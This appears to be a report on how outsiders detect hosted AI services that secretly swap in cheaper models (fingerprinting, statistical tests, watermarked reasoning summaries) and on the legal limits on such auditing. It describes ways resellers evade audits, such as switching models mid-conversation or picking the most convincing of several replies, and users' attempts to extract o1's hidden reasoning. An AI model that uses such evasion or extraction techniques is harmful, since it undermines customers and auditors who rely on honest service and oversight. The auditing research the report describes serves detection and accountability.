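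The researchers collected 143,955 replies, including those from substitute models. The honest services were 26 endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two models with public weights. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. When a substitute model handled 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and reply length. An audit required less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

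The table gives the power for some of these combinations, with 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long replies at most 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Replies | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
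| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The threshold explains some of these figures. For short replies from Qwen, the auditor flags a provider only if at least eight of the 200 replies are atypical. With ρ = 0.05, the provider substitutes about 10 replies on average but sometimes fewer than eight. Even if all the substituted replies and none of the others were atypical, the test would catch the provider only about 79% of the time. The result for DeepSeek, 76%, is close to that limit.

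Substitution with the older Qwen model is harder to detect, and it is tempting for a provider because customers would be unlikely to notice. The test almost never caught it, even with 400 requests, when the replies were long and came from the Qwen developer's own platform.

When Mei and colleagues calibrated the MMD and rank tests on the same wide range of honest configurations, both had zero power against 10% substitution. The earlier papers assumed the auditor knew the provider's settings, so this result doesn't contradict them. Mei and colleagues also had to adapt both tests, and they gave the MMD test only two replies per prompt in the main comparison. A separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt detected nothing either.

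The results call for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers simulated the substitution by mixing real replies from the substitutes with replies from their own copy of the advertised model, rather than catching a provider cheating. Second, the false-alarm rate leaves out ten endpoints with unusual settings. One of these openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. On long replies, the test flagged five endpoints that ran Gemma at 4-bit precision in between 2% and 53% of audits. Whether those count as false alarms depends on whether a customer who pays for Gemma should expect full precision.

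### Fingerprints and shadow APIs

The tests so far check whether a service matches one particular model, while fingerprinting identifies which of many known models it most resembles. LLMmap, a widely used fingerprinting tool, sends the service a set of carefully chosen questions, converts the replies into a list of numbers, and reports the model in its database whose list is closest.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to investigate shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. The researchers identified 17 of these services, which 187 academic papers had used. If a service supplied a different model from the one it advertised, the papers that relied on it attribute their results to the wrong model.

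The researchers audited three of the services between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised at 11 endpoints (46%). At three more (12.5%), it identified the advertised model, but the replies were unusually far from the official ones. The researchers chose popular services with a wide selection of models, and they do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

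They also tried both LLMmap and the MMD test on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute:

| Method | Correct decisions | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 96% | 3% | 5% |
| MMD test | 88% | 5% | 19% |

With error rates like these, chance alone is very unlikely to explain 11 mismatches in 24. The evidence that LLMmap named the right substitutes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues warn that a match "supports but does not prove" the identity of the model behind an endpoint, and their own results support that caution.

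LLMmap identified endpoints sold as GPT-5 on two services as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap always returns the closest match in its database, so the services may have been using another capable model that the database did not include. LLMmap did recognise GLM-4-9B when it was swapped in for GPT-5 in the controlled test, but this does not show that every match to GLM-4-9B is correct.

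In two other mismatches, one service's GPT-4o mini looked like GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5 mini looked like GPT-5. A reseller would normally lose money by serving the larger model, so these may be errors by the tool. A financial motive is more plausible on two services where DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its ordinary chat model, which uses less computation for each answer.

A correct fingerprint did not guarantee the model's full performance either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's official API. The researchers suggest that the services used the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money.

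### When a conversation changes the fingerprint

Fingerprinting and two-sample tests usually put each question in a new conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) showed that this can lead an auditor to either a false match or a false mismatch.

A reseller can answer the first few messages with the genuine model and then switch to a cheaper one. Most of the savings come from the later messages, which cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. In Tian's eight-message conversations, switching after the fourth message would have cut the reseller's bill by 52% to 61%.

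The switch also makes the substitute harder to detect, because a model that continues another model's conversation imitates the earlier model's style. A text classifier recognised DeepSeek as an impostor for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations, but only 72% of the time after a switch. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. To check that style was the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier messages in the style of a third model, and the substitute's replies became more like that model's.

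An auditor can avoid the disguise by asking for something random. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a tool that audits services in this way and estimates what share of requests they reroute. The method works because models asked for a random answer strongly favor certain ones. In a new conversation, one version of Gemma gave 3 as its "random" digit 94% of the time. Tian found that similar questions exposed every substitute, even after a switch.

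However, the preferences change as a conversation grows. After a long one, the same Gemma model gave 7 in 77% of cases. An auditor who compared those answers with answers from new conversations would have accused an honest Gemma service of serving a different model every time, and an honest Sonnet service 28% of the time. Random-number questions are also easy for a reseller to spot and pass to the real model. Asking the model for its name is no use either, since DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

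In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the auditor picks points in the conversation to check and sends the same history up to each point to the developer's official API four times. A classifier scores how much each reply resembles the advertised model, and the auditor ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones by score.

If the reseller is honest, its reply is one of five from the same model and has a one-in-five chance of looking the least genuine. One such result proves nothing, but the chance of an honest reseller getting it in four checks in a row is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. LINEUP combines the ranks from several checks in a similar way, so it needs no threshold based on earlier data.

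Tian tested LINEUP on two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with six combinations of advertised model and substitute. After four checks, it detected 81% of the conversations with a substitute and wrongly flagged 5.6% of those without one. Each audit took 16 requests to the official API and cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The resellers were simulated. A reseller that knew how the classifier worked could generate several replies and send the most convincing one. In tests on open models, choosing the best of eight replies cut detection from 90% to 78%, but it also made the substitute's output cost eight times as much.

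### Checking reasoning summaries

Some services hide a model's reasoning and show users only a short summary next to the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes using these summaries to identify the model. Its method, SUMMARK, adds a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can detect.

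Before the service launches, a trusted auditor uses a key to choose a different set of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model so that the model uses tokens from its own set more often when writing summaries. Later, the auditor counts how many tokens in a published summary come from the advertised model's set. If there are too few for a summary of that length, another model probably wrote it.

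With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, SUMMARK detected an average of 97.5% of substitutions for general questions and more than 99.9% for mathematics and code. The four models in the main experiments had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Deleting or reordering parts of a summary had little effect on detection, but translating it into another language and back cut the average detection rate for mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a provider who trained a substitute to imitate watermarked summaries could fool the auditor 63% of the time.

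Outsiders cannot run SUMMARK on their own, because the provider has to let the auditor prepare each model and then has to use the add-ons. SUMMARK also checks only the summary, so it would not detect a provider that used the advertised model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer.

### No reference copy of closed models

The rank test and API-TAIL both need the advertised model's weights. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders cannot generate trusted replies or calculate how surprising a reply is. LINEUP can test resellers without the weights by treating the developer's API as genuine. When the developer's own service is in doubt, outsiders have nothing independent to compare it with.

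Outsiders can still check whether the service has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can use the same API at an earlier date as P.

| Comparison | What a difference would show | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller and the developer's API, at the same time | The reseller's service is not equivalent | Different settings or an added system prompt |
| The developer's API now and at an earlier date | The service has changed | A software update or new instructions |
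| The developer's app and its API | The app's replies differ | The app adds instructions, memory or tools |

A clear shift in a model's replies under identical settings can be enough to disprove a developer's claim that the model has not changed since its release, even if nobody knows what changed. But small shifts may be common. In one of Tian's early runs, which collected the official replies two to four days after the replies under test, LINEUP wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. To make a convincing case, an auditor would need repeated measurements before and after the suspected change, and a record of the exact model version and settings.

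Finding no difference is weaker evidence. If the developer had served a cheaper model from the first day, the earlier replies would have come from that model too and would match the later ones. Published benchmark scores offer a partial check, because a service that scores far below them is not delivering what the developer described. But several models can reach the same score, and a developer could use the stronger model whenever it recognised a benchmark question.

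Outsiders can check a closed product slightly more easily if it is built on an open model, because they can obtain that model and compare the two. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on Kimi K2.5. But Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 much further, so a test that reacts to a single pass of fine-tuning would almost certainly report that the two models differ. The test could not show that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. People learned that from an identifier in the app's traffic.

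The developer of a closed model decides what the model's name covers. If a company quantises a model and keeps the name, an outsider may detect the change, but whether it counts as substitution depends on what the company promised. Outsiders would need evidence from inside the service to confirm which model is running, such as a report from secure hardware on what software it has loaded.

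## Copyright and computer-access law

Outsiders look for undisclosed AI mainly by decompiling apps, decrypting their own traffic and probing companies' APIs. Decompiling copies someone else's code, so copyright law matters most. Probing an API means using someone else's computer, so anti-hacking law is relevant. Decrypting one's own traffic can involve both kinds of law, as well as wiretapping law. Companies' terms of service often forbid all three acts, but breaching a contract is separate from breaking these laws.

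### Decompiling an app on one's own phone: United States

A decompiler copies a program and translates it, and copyright normally reserves both acts to the owner. US courts can excuse them as fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had disassembled Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted this as fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study how the programs worked and no other way to do it. Someone who decompiles an app to find an undisclosed model can make the same argument, although the best-known cases concern companies that wanted to make compatible products.

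Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, also forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that this is a separate question from whether someone copied or modified the work. A researcher who decrypts an app's files can therefore violate section 1201 even if everything they do afterwards is fair use. The copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act, and wilful circumvention for profit is a crime.

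Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door remote controls. The Ninth Circuit did not require one in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. Many of the largest AI companies are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so researchers can't count on the Federal Circuit's more lenient rule.

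Section 1201 applies only if reaching the work normally requires a key, a password or some other authorised process. An encrypted model file or a packed app probably meets this test. Renaming an app's functions probably doesn't, because anyone can still read the code. Copying an unencrypted model, like many of those in the ModelXRay survey, doesn't bypass any such protection. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, since a training process sets them. But copyright does cover the code around them, so this uncertainty is little help to someone who has to decrypt the whole app.

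Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into section 1201. Four of them come close to this kind of research:

| Exception | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, 1201(f) | Breaking a lock to make an independently created program work with others | Interoperability must be the sole purpose |
| Encryption research, 1201(g) | Finding flaws in encryption that protects copyrighted works | The researcher must first try to get permission |
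| Personal information, 1201(i) | Disabling the undisclosed collection of data about a user's online activities | The act must have no other effect on access to the work |
| Security testing, 1201(j) | Testing a computer for security flaws | The computer's owner or operator must authorise it |

The exception for personal information protects people who want to stop undisclosed data collection, but a researcher usually wants to leave the collection running, record what it does and publish the results.

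Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists one for good-faith security research. It lets researchers bypass access controls on software on a device they lawfully acquired, without asking the software company. They must be looking for a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make devices or their users safer.

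Another exemption covers jailbreaking a phone so that it can run other software. This helps a researcher who roots a phone to install Frida, but it does not cover decrypting someone else's app. A third covers investigations into whether a program infringes open-source software. It is available only to someone with the right to sue over the infringement, such as a developer whose open-source code the app may contain, or to a person acting on their behalf.

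The Librarian of Congress can exempt only the act of breaking a digital lock. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. A laboratory may therefore be free to publish what it found in an encrypted app but not the decryption script that others would need to check the finding.

### Decompiling an app on one's own phone: EU and UK

The EU's Software Directive of 2009 has separate rules for running a program and for decompiling it. Article 5(3) lets anyone with the right to use a program observe, study or test how it works, to determine the ideas and principles behind any part of it, provided they do so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. That purpose is broad enough to include a search for hidden AI. When West and colleagues held photos in front of TikTok's camera and recorded the age estimates,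 they were studying how a program worked while it ran.

Article 6 of the EU Software Directive permits decompilation without the copyright owner's consent only when it is indispensable for making an independently created program interoperate with others. It also forbids using the resulting information for other purposes, or sharing it unless interoperability requires it. A researcher who decompiled an app to look for a face-recognition model and then published the result would fail nearly every condition.

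The EU's Court of Justice accepted a second reason to decompile in *Top System v. Belgian State* (2021). Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, had decompiled part of a program to switch off a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program as far as necessary to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the conditions of Article 6. The ruling is of limited use here because a hidden model that works as its developer intended is not an error in this sense.

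Hooking a running function falls somewhere between Articles 5(3) and 6. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the Court of Justice found that copyright in a game program did not prevent the use of a cheating device that changed the values the game stored in memory but not its code. A researcher who swaps one photo for another as an app runs does something similar. However, Frida usually also rewrites a few of the app's instructions in memory, which Datel's device did not do.

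A newer exception may help with automated searches. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital material to generate information, and Article 4 expressly applies to computer programs. A survey of thousands of apps fits this definition fairly well. However, copyright owners can opt out, and it is uncertain whether the exception covers every step of decompilation.

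European law is milder than section 1201 on removing technical protection from computer programs. The Software Directive targets people who trade in tools for removing protection, rather than those who remove it. A stricter ban covers other works, and in *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014) the Court of Justice applied it to video games because they combine code with images and sound. A company could try the same argument for an app.

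The UK has kept most of these rules in its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. People may study a program as they run it, and may decompile it for interoperability. The Act also allows fair copying for non-commercial research, but that exception expressly excludes converting a program into a higher-level language, which is what a decompiler does. UK academics therefore can't rely on the research exception to decompile a program.

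Trade secrets law is more permissive. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, people may learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. US law also does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. But these rules can be of little help if the work infringes copyright. In the English case *Mars v. Teknowledge* (1999), a company had reverse engineered the encrypted software in a coin-checking device that anyone could buy. The judge found no breach of confidence, but the company had still infringed copyright.

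### Decrypting one's own traffic

Wiretapping laws protect people from eavesdroppers, so they don't readily apply to users who record their own traffic. The US Wiretap Act generally allows a party to a communication to intercept it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive restricts interception by people other than the users concerned. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, interception occurs only if the content becomes available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient.

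Telemetry is a slightly harder case because the app generates and sends it without a request from the user. A company could argue that it is both the sender and the recipient, which would make the user the eavesdropper. This argument seems weak, since the data leaves the user's device over a connection the user controls, but few courts have had reason to consider it.

The risk is greater when the traffic contains other people's words. Some US states, including California, require all parties to consent before a confidential communication is recorded. A researcher who tests how an AI assistant summarises group chats can avoid this problem by writing all the messages and using test accounts. Invented data, like cereblab's planted strings, is also easier to recognise in the traffic.

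Section 1201 could also apply if the encryption of the traffic controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the system prompt that an app sends with each request. A company would have to argue that TLS is meant to restrict its own customer's access. The user has a good counterargument, because TLS is meant to keep out strangers and the user's device is one of the two ends meant to read the data. Certificate pinning gives the company a better argument because it stops the device's owner from reading the traffic.

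Defeating pinning can also raise the copyright problems described above, since the researcher has to alter the app. But Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate, so cereblab could read the traffic without changing the program.

In all three jurisdictions, passively recording traffic is also unlikely to count as hacking, because the proxy forwards requests the app would have sent anyway and the company's servers respond as they normally would. This changes once a researcher edits a request or sends a new one.

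### Probing a company's API: United States

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". For many years, prosecutors and companies could argue that anyone who broke a website's rules had exceeded their authorized access.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or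 databases that are off limits to them, not when they use the parts open to them with a bad motive.

Most tests of model substitution pass it easily. An auditor who pays for an account and sends 200 prompts has entered through an open gate, even if the purpose is to catch the company cheating. But the court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether a contract or policy can also close one. A federal district court had considered that question a year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. The judge concluded that breaking such terms was not a crime under the CFAA, but other courts don't have to follow that decision.

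A company can withdraw one person's permission to use its computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A researcher who receives such a letter and then opens a new account under another name is therefore in a much weaker position than one who only ignored the terms of use.

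Server addresses found by static analysis carry a different risk, because the company may never have meant outsiders to use them. In 2010 two men discovered that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the device's ID number. They ran a script that guessed ID numbers and collected more than 100,000 email addresses. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, under the CFAA. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because the trial had taken place in the wrong state, without deciding whether a request to an unprotected server can be a crime.

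The Justice Department addressed some of these fears in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people doing good-faith security research. The policy defines such research much as the DMCA exemption does, with the same focus on security flaws. The department also told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. It can revise or withdraw the policy without Congress, so researchers need to check the current Justice Manual before relying on the policy. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the CFAA.

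### Probing a company's API: EU and UK

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish serious cases of unauthorised access that involve breaching a security measure. Its preamble adds that violating terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. Sending ordinary prompts through one's own account should therefore be safe from criminal charges, even if the terms forbid it.

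National courts can still count even an easily found password as a security measure. In 2021 a German programmer was investigating a problem for a client of Modern Solution, which makes software for online retailers. The programmer found a password in readable form inside the company's program, used it to connect to a database, and discovered that the data of about 700,000 people was exposed. A court in Jülich fined the programmer €3,000 in 2024, and a higher court in Aachen upheld the verdict. Anyone who searches an app for AI services may find a key or password in the same way, and reporting that it is there is much safer than trying it.

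In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control that kind of access nor consent from someone who does. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not extend to other accounts. This resembles the approach in *Van Buren*, but UK courts have said less about whether a company's terms of service can limit its consent.

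The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for research in the public interest. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal and then worried that the website was fraudulent. He altered the site's address to see whether the server would reveal other folders. He found nothing and did no damage, but the court fined him £400.

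Campaigners have asked for a legal defence for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards. Belgium and Portugal have already passed laws that protect people who look for and report vulnerabilities. Until Parliament does the same, UK researchers depend on a company's consent and on prosecutors' judgement.

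### When the finding is not a security flaw

Most of these protections assume that a researcher is looking for a vulnerability or trying to make two programs work together. Undisclosed AI often involves neither. The table applies the usual definition of security research to cases from earlier sections:

| What the researcher looks for | Example | Does it count as a security flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and unread files leaving the computer | Grok Build | Probably |
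| An unreleased face-recognition system | NameTag | Arguably, if it could expose faceprints |
| Age estimates that are less accurate for some groups | TikTok | Probably not |
| A switch to another model for emotional messages | ChatGPT | No |
| A cheaper model under an expensive model's name | Shadow APIs | No, though it may be fraud |

Research marked "no" in this table can still be legal. Most of these discoveries required breaking few or no digital locks. Users found ChatGPT's router, for example, in data their own browsers had received. A "no" matters when the evidence is behind encryption or another barrier, because the researcher then needs an exception and may not have one.

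The DMCA exemption for security research applies only to people who access a program "solely" for that purpose. A study whose published aim is to measure racial bias would have difficulty meeting that condition, even if its investigators also looked for vulnerabilities in the hidden model.

### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

In the 2024 rulemaking, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption that would have filled part of this gap. It would have let researchers bypass locks on AI systems to study their trustworthiness, including bias, sexually explicit output and copyright infringement. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported in October that the Copyright Office had denied the request.

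The supporters' best argument was that the law protected people who tested for security flaws but not those who tested for other harms, although both used the same methods. A researcher might find one prompt that makes a model reveal private data and another that makes it reject job applicants of one race. Only the first is clearly a security flaw, but the second could do as much harm. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The security exemption had a useful record because researchers had worked under it for years.

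Opponents objected that the proposal was too broad and that its supporters had too little evidence. "Trustworthiness" has no fixed meaning, and almost anyone who bypasses a model's safeguards could claim to be testing it. Copyright owners also had reason to worry because some safeguards stop models from reproducing protected books or songs. Even the name of the proposed class varied. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) calls it "generative AI research", while NTIA's letter (2024) calls it "AI trustworthiness research".

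Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, acknowledged that the trustworthiness of AI mattered but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. The main legal obstacle was causation, because anyone seeking an exemption must show that section 1201 itself prevents their lawful work. Perlmutter found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms". An exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

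The Register had applied the same test to a request from academics who analyse large collections of films and books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that they wanted to share their collections with other universities to avoid building the same one twice. The Register found that much of their difficulty came from the cost of preparing the material. One researcher at Bowdoin College had spent only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant on buying DVDs and breaking their digital locks. But the wording of the existing exemption also hindered the researchers, so the Register recommended letting outside academics use the collections through secure access.

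This reasoning is convincing for a model on a company's servers, which researchers can reach only on the company's terms, but much less so for an encrypted model on a researcher's own phone. The company can't cut off access to that model by suspending an account, and the encryption and the law against breaking it may be the main obstacles. A narrower petition, limited to models already on people's own devices, would therefore have a stronger argument on causation than the petition that failed.

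### The 2027 rulemaking

The next review of the exemptions is already under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for proposing new ones. On 28 October the Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which now has to go through the full process. The exemptions it intends to renew include the one for good-faith security research, according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026). Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

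In the dispute over the medical device exemption, manufacturers submitted new evidence, and the Office decided that its earlier record might no longer be reliable, even though an appeals court had rejected the manufacturers' challenge to the exemption in September. Security researchers and others who rely on exemptions could face the same kind of opposition in any later cycle.

The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted the proposals into ten classes. One would let people jailbreak smart televisions to remove automatic content recognition, which identifies what is on the screen. It addresses concerns similar to those behind the TikTok and Instagram studies, since the software recognises content on a device the viewer owns. But the exemption is meant for removing the software, so it might still not cover someone who wanted to study how the software worked.

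Gayed also quotes the Office's view that an existing exemption lets academics break digital locks to compile data for training AI models. A university researcher who meets its conditions may therefore unlock thousands of books to build a model, but has no equivalent permission to unlock a company's model and test it for bias.

Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due on 22 March. Hearings will follow in the spring. Anyone who missed the August deadline will normally have to wait for the next cycle, whose exemptions would start in October 2030. The institution that decides may also change before then, because the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028 in June 2026. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026) criticises the bill as a fundamental change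 presented as a technical reorganisation.

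## Terms of service, takedowns and promises not to sue

A researcher can breach a contract without breaking any law. People who use an AI product accept its terms of service, which usually restrict reverse engineering and automated use. If a user breaches the terms, the company can close the account or sue. It can also use copyright law to have published code removed.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its apps as well as its websites, forbid users to decompile its services or try to discover their "underlying components", including its models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to reduce its services to "human-readable form", which is what decompiling does. Both companies make an exception where the law does not allow the ban.

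Google (2026) has a narrower rule in its general terms, which forbid reverse engineering only when the aim is to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information and the law does not allow it. An unannounced model could still count as proprietary information. Meta's terms for Facebook, as revised in 2025, require permission to decompile its products, except where the law allows it or the work relates to Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. SpaceXSI (2026), the maker of Grok and formerly called xAI, bans reverse engineering in its acceptable use policy in much the same words as OpenAI does.

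| Company | Reverse engineering | Automated use | Testing of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, unless the law protects it | No automatic extraction of data or output | No "unsolicited safety testing" |
| Anthropic | Banned, unless the law protects it | No scraping, and no bots without an API key | No bypassing of protective measures |
| Google | Banned if it aims to extract proprietary information, unless the law allows it | No automated access that its web pages tell programs to avoid | Adversarial prompts only in Google's own testing programmes |
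| Meta | Permission needed, unless the law or its bug bounty allows it | No automated data collection without permission | Some kinds, through its bug bounty |
| SpaceXSI | Banned, unless the law protects it | No unauthorised bots, and no scraping | Only by an official red team or with written consent |

A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

The bans on automated use are less of a problem for tests of model substitution, because an API is meant for programs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) expressly allow research, evaluation and benchmarking, as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model. They also require resellers of direct access to OpenAI's models to get its approval, so an unapproved shadow API that a researcher audits may itself be in breach.

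Other API terms are less clear. In May 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from extracting or replicating its models. A later version also forbids reverse engineering "any component" of the service. Fingerprinting identifies a model without recovering any of its weights, so it probably falls outside the older wording. It is debatable whether it counts as reverse engineering under the newer wording.

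xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses once went further and banned tools used to "benchmark" its services. SpaceXSI's current acceptable use policy, which also binds its business customers, does not mention benchmarking.

Some of the broadest terms are undefined. OpenAI includes "unsolicited safety testing" in a list of banned uses that also covers breaking into other people's systems. The phrase could mean testing OpenAI's models without an invitation, or using them to test someone else's system. A careful researcher would have to assume that both are banned. Anthropic forbids any conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover using Claude Code to gather evidence for an accurate but embarrassing report about Claude Code.

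### Where the law overrides the contract

In the EU, companies cannot use a contract to take away some of the rights described in the previous section. Article 8 of the Software Directive voids any contract term that conflicts with the right to decompile a program for interoperability or the right to observe, study and test it while running it. The UK has the same rule.

The right to study a running program is more useful for finding undisclosed AI, since it does not depend on interoperability. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), a company had bought a licence for a program and studied how it worked to write a competing one. The EU's Court of Justice held that the licence could not prohibit this studying, even if the company's purpose went beyond what the licence allowed. So a researcher in France who holds photos in front of an app's camera and records the results can probably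 ignore a clause that forbids this.

Article 8 does not help a researcher who decompiles an app only to publish what is inside, because the directive gives no right to do that. The article's protection is for people who have the right to use a copy of a program. Someone who sends prompts to ChatGPT has no copy of the model, so OpenAI can probably still enforce its terms against probing the server.

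US law gives contracts more force. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed the copying as fair use. The exception for "applicable law" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms may therefore give an American researcher little protection.

In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of a product. It would give a customer a good defense against a company that tried to silence them to protect its reputation. But the law has an exception for trade secrets, and it does not cover the decompiling done before the review.

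### Losing an account

Companies can enforce their policies "by terminating accounts or taking legal action", as Longpre and colleagues put it in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Closing an account is much easier because the company does not have to go to court or prove any loss.

Protection against losing an account varies by company. Google promises advance notice and a chance to respond when reasonably possible, and it closes accounts for "material" or repeated breaches. But a Google account may also hold a researcher's email and documents, so losing it could do far more harm than losing access to a chatbot. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company close an account without notice or a refund, though for European users it must have a "reasonable and valid basis". Its enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026) usually give business customers at least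 two working days to fix a problem before a suspension. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all let people appeal, but the appeal goes to the company itself.

OpenAI threatened to ban users in September 2024, days after it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. ChatGPT showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. When some people tried to make the model reveal it, OpenAI emailed them to warn that they could lose access for further violations. Several said they had only used the phrase "reasoning trace" in a prompt. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug bounty at Mozilla, complained that the warning hindered safety research.

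Press reports at the time described warnings, not bans, so it is unclear how many people lost access. OpenAI's current policy is more specific and forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning "through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards". Asking the model how it reached an answer probably does not breach that clause.

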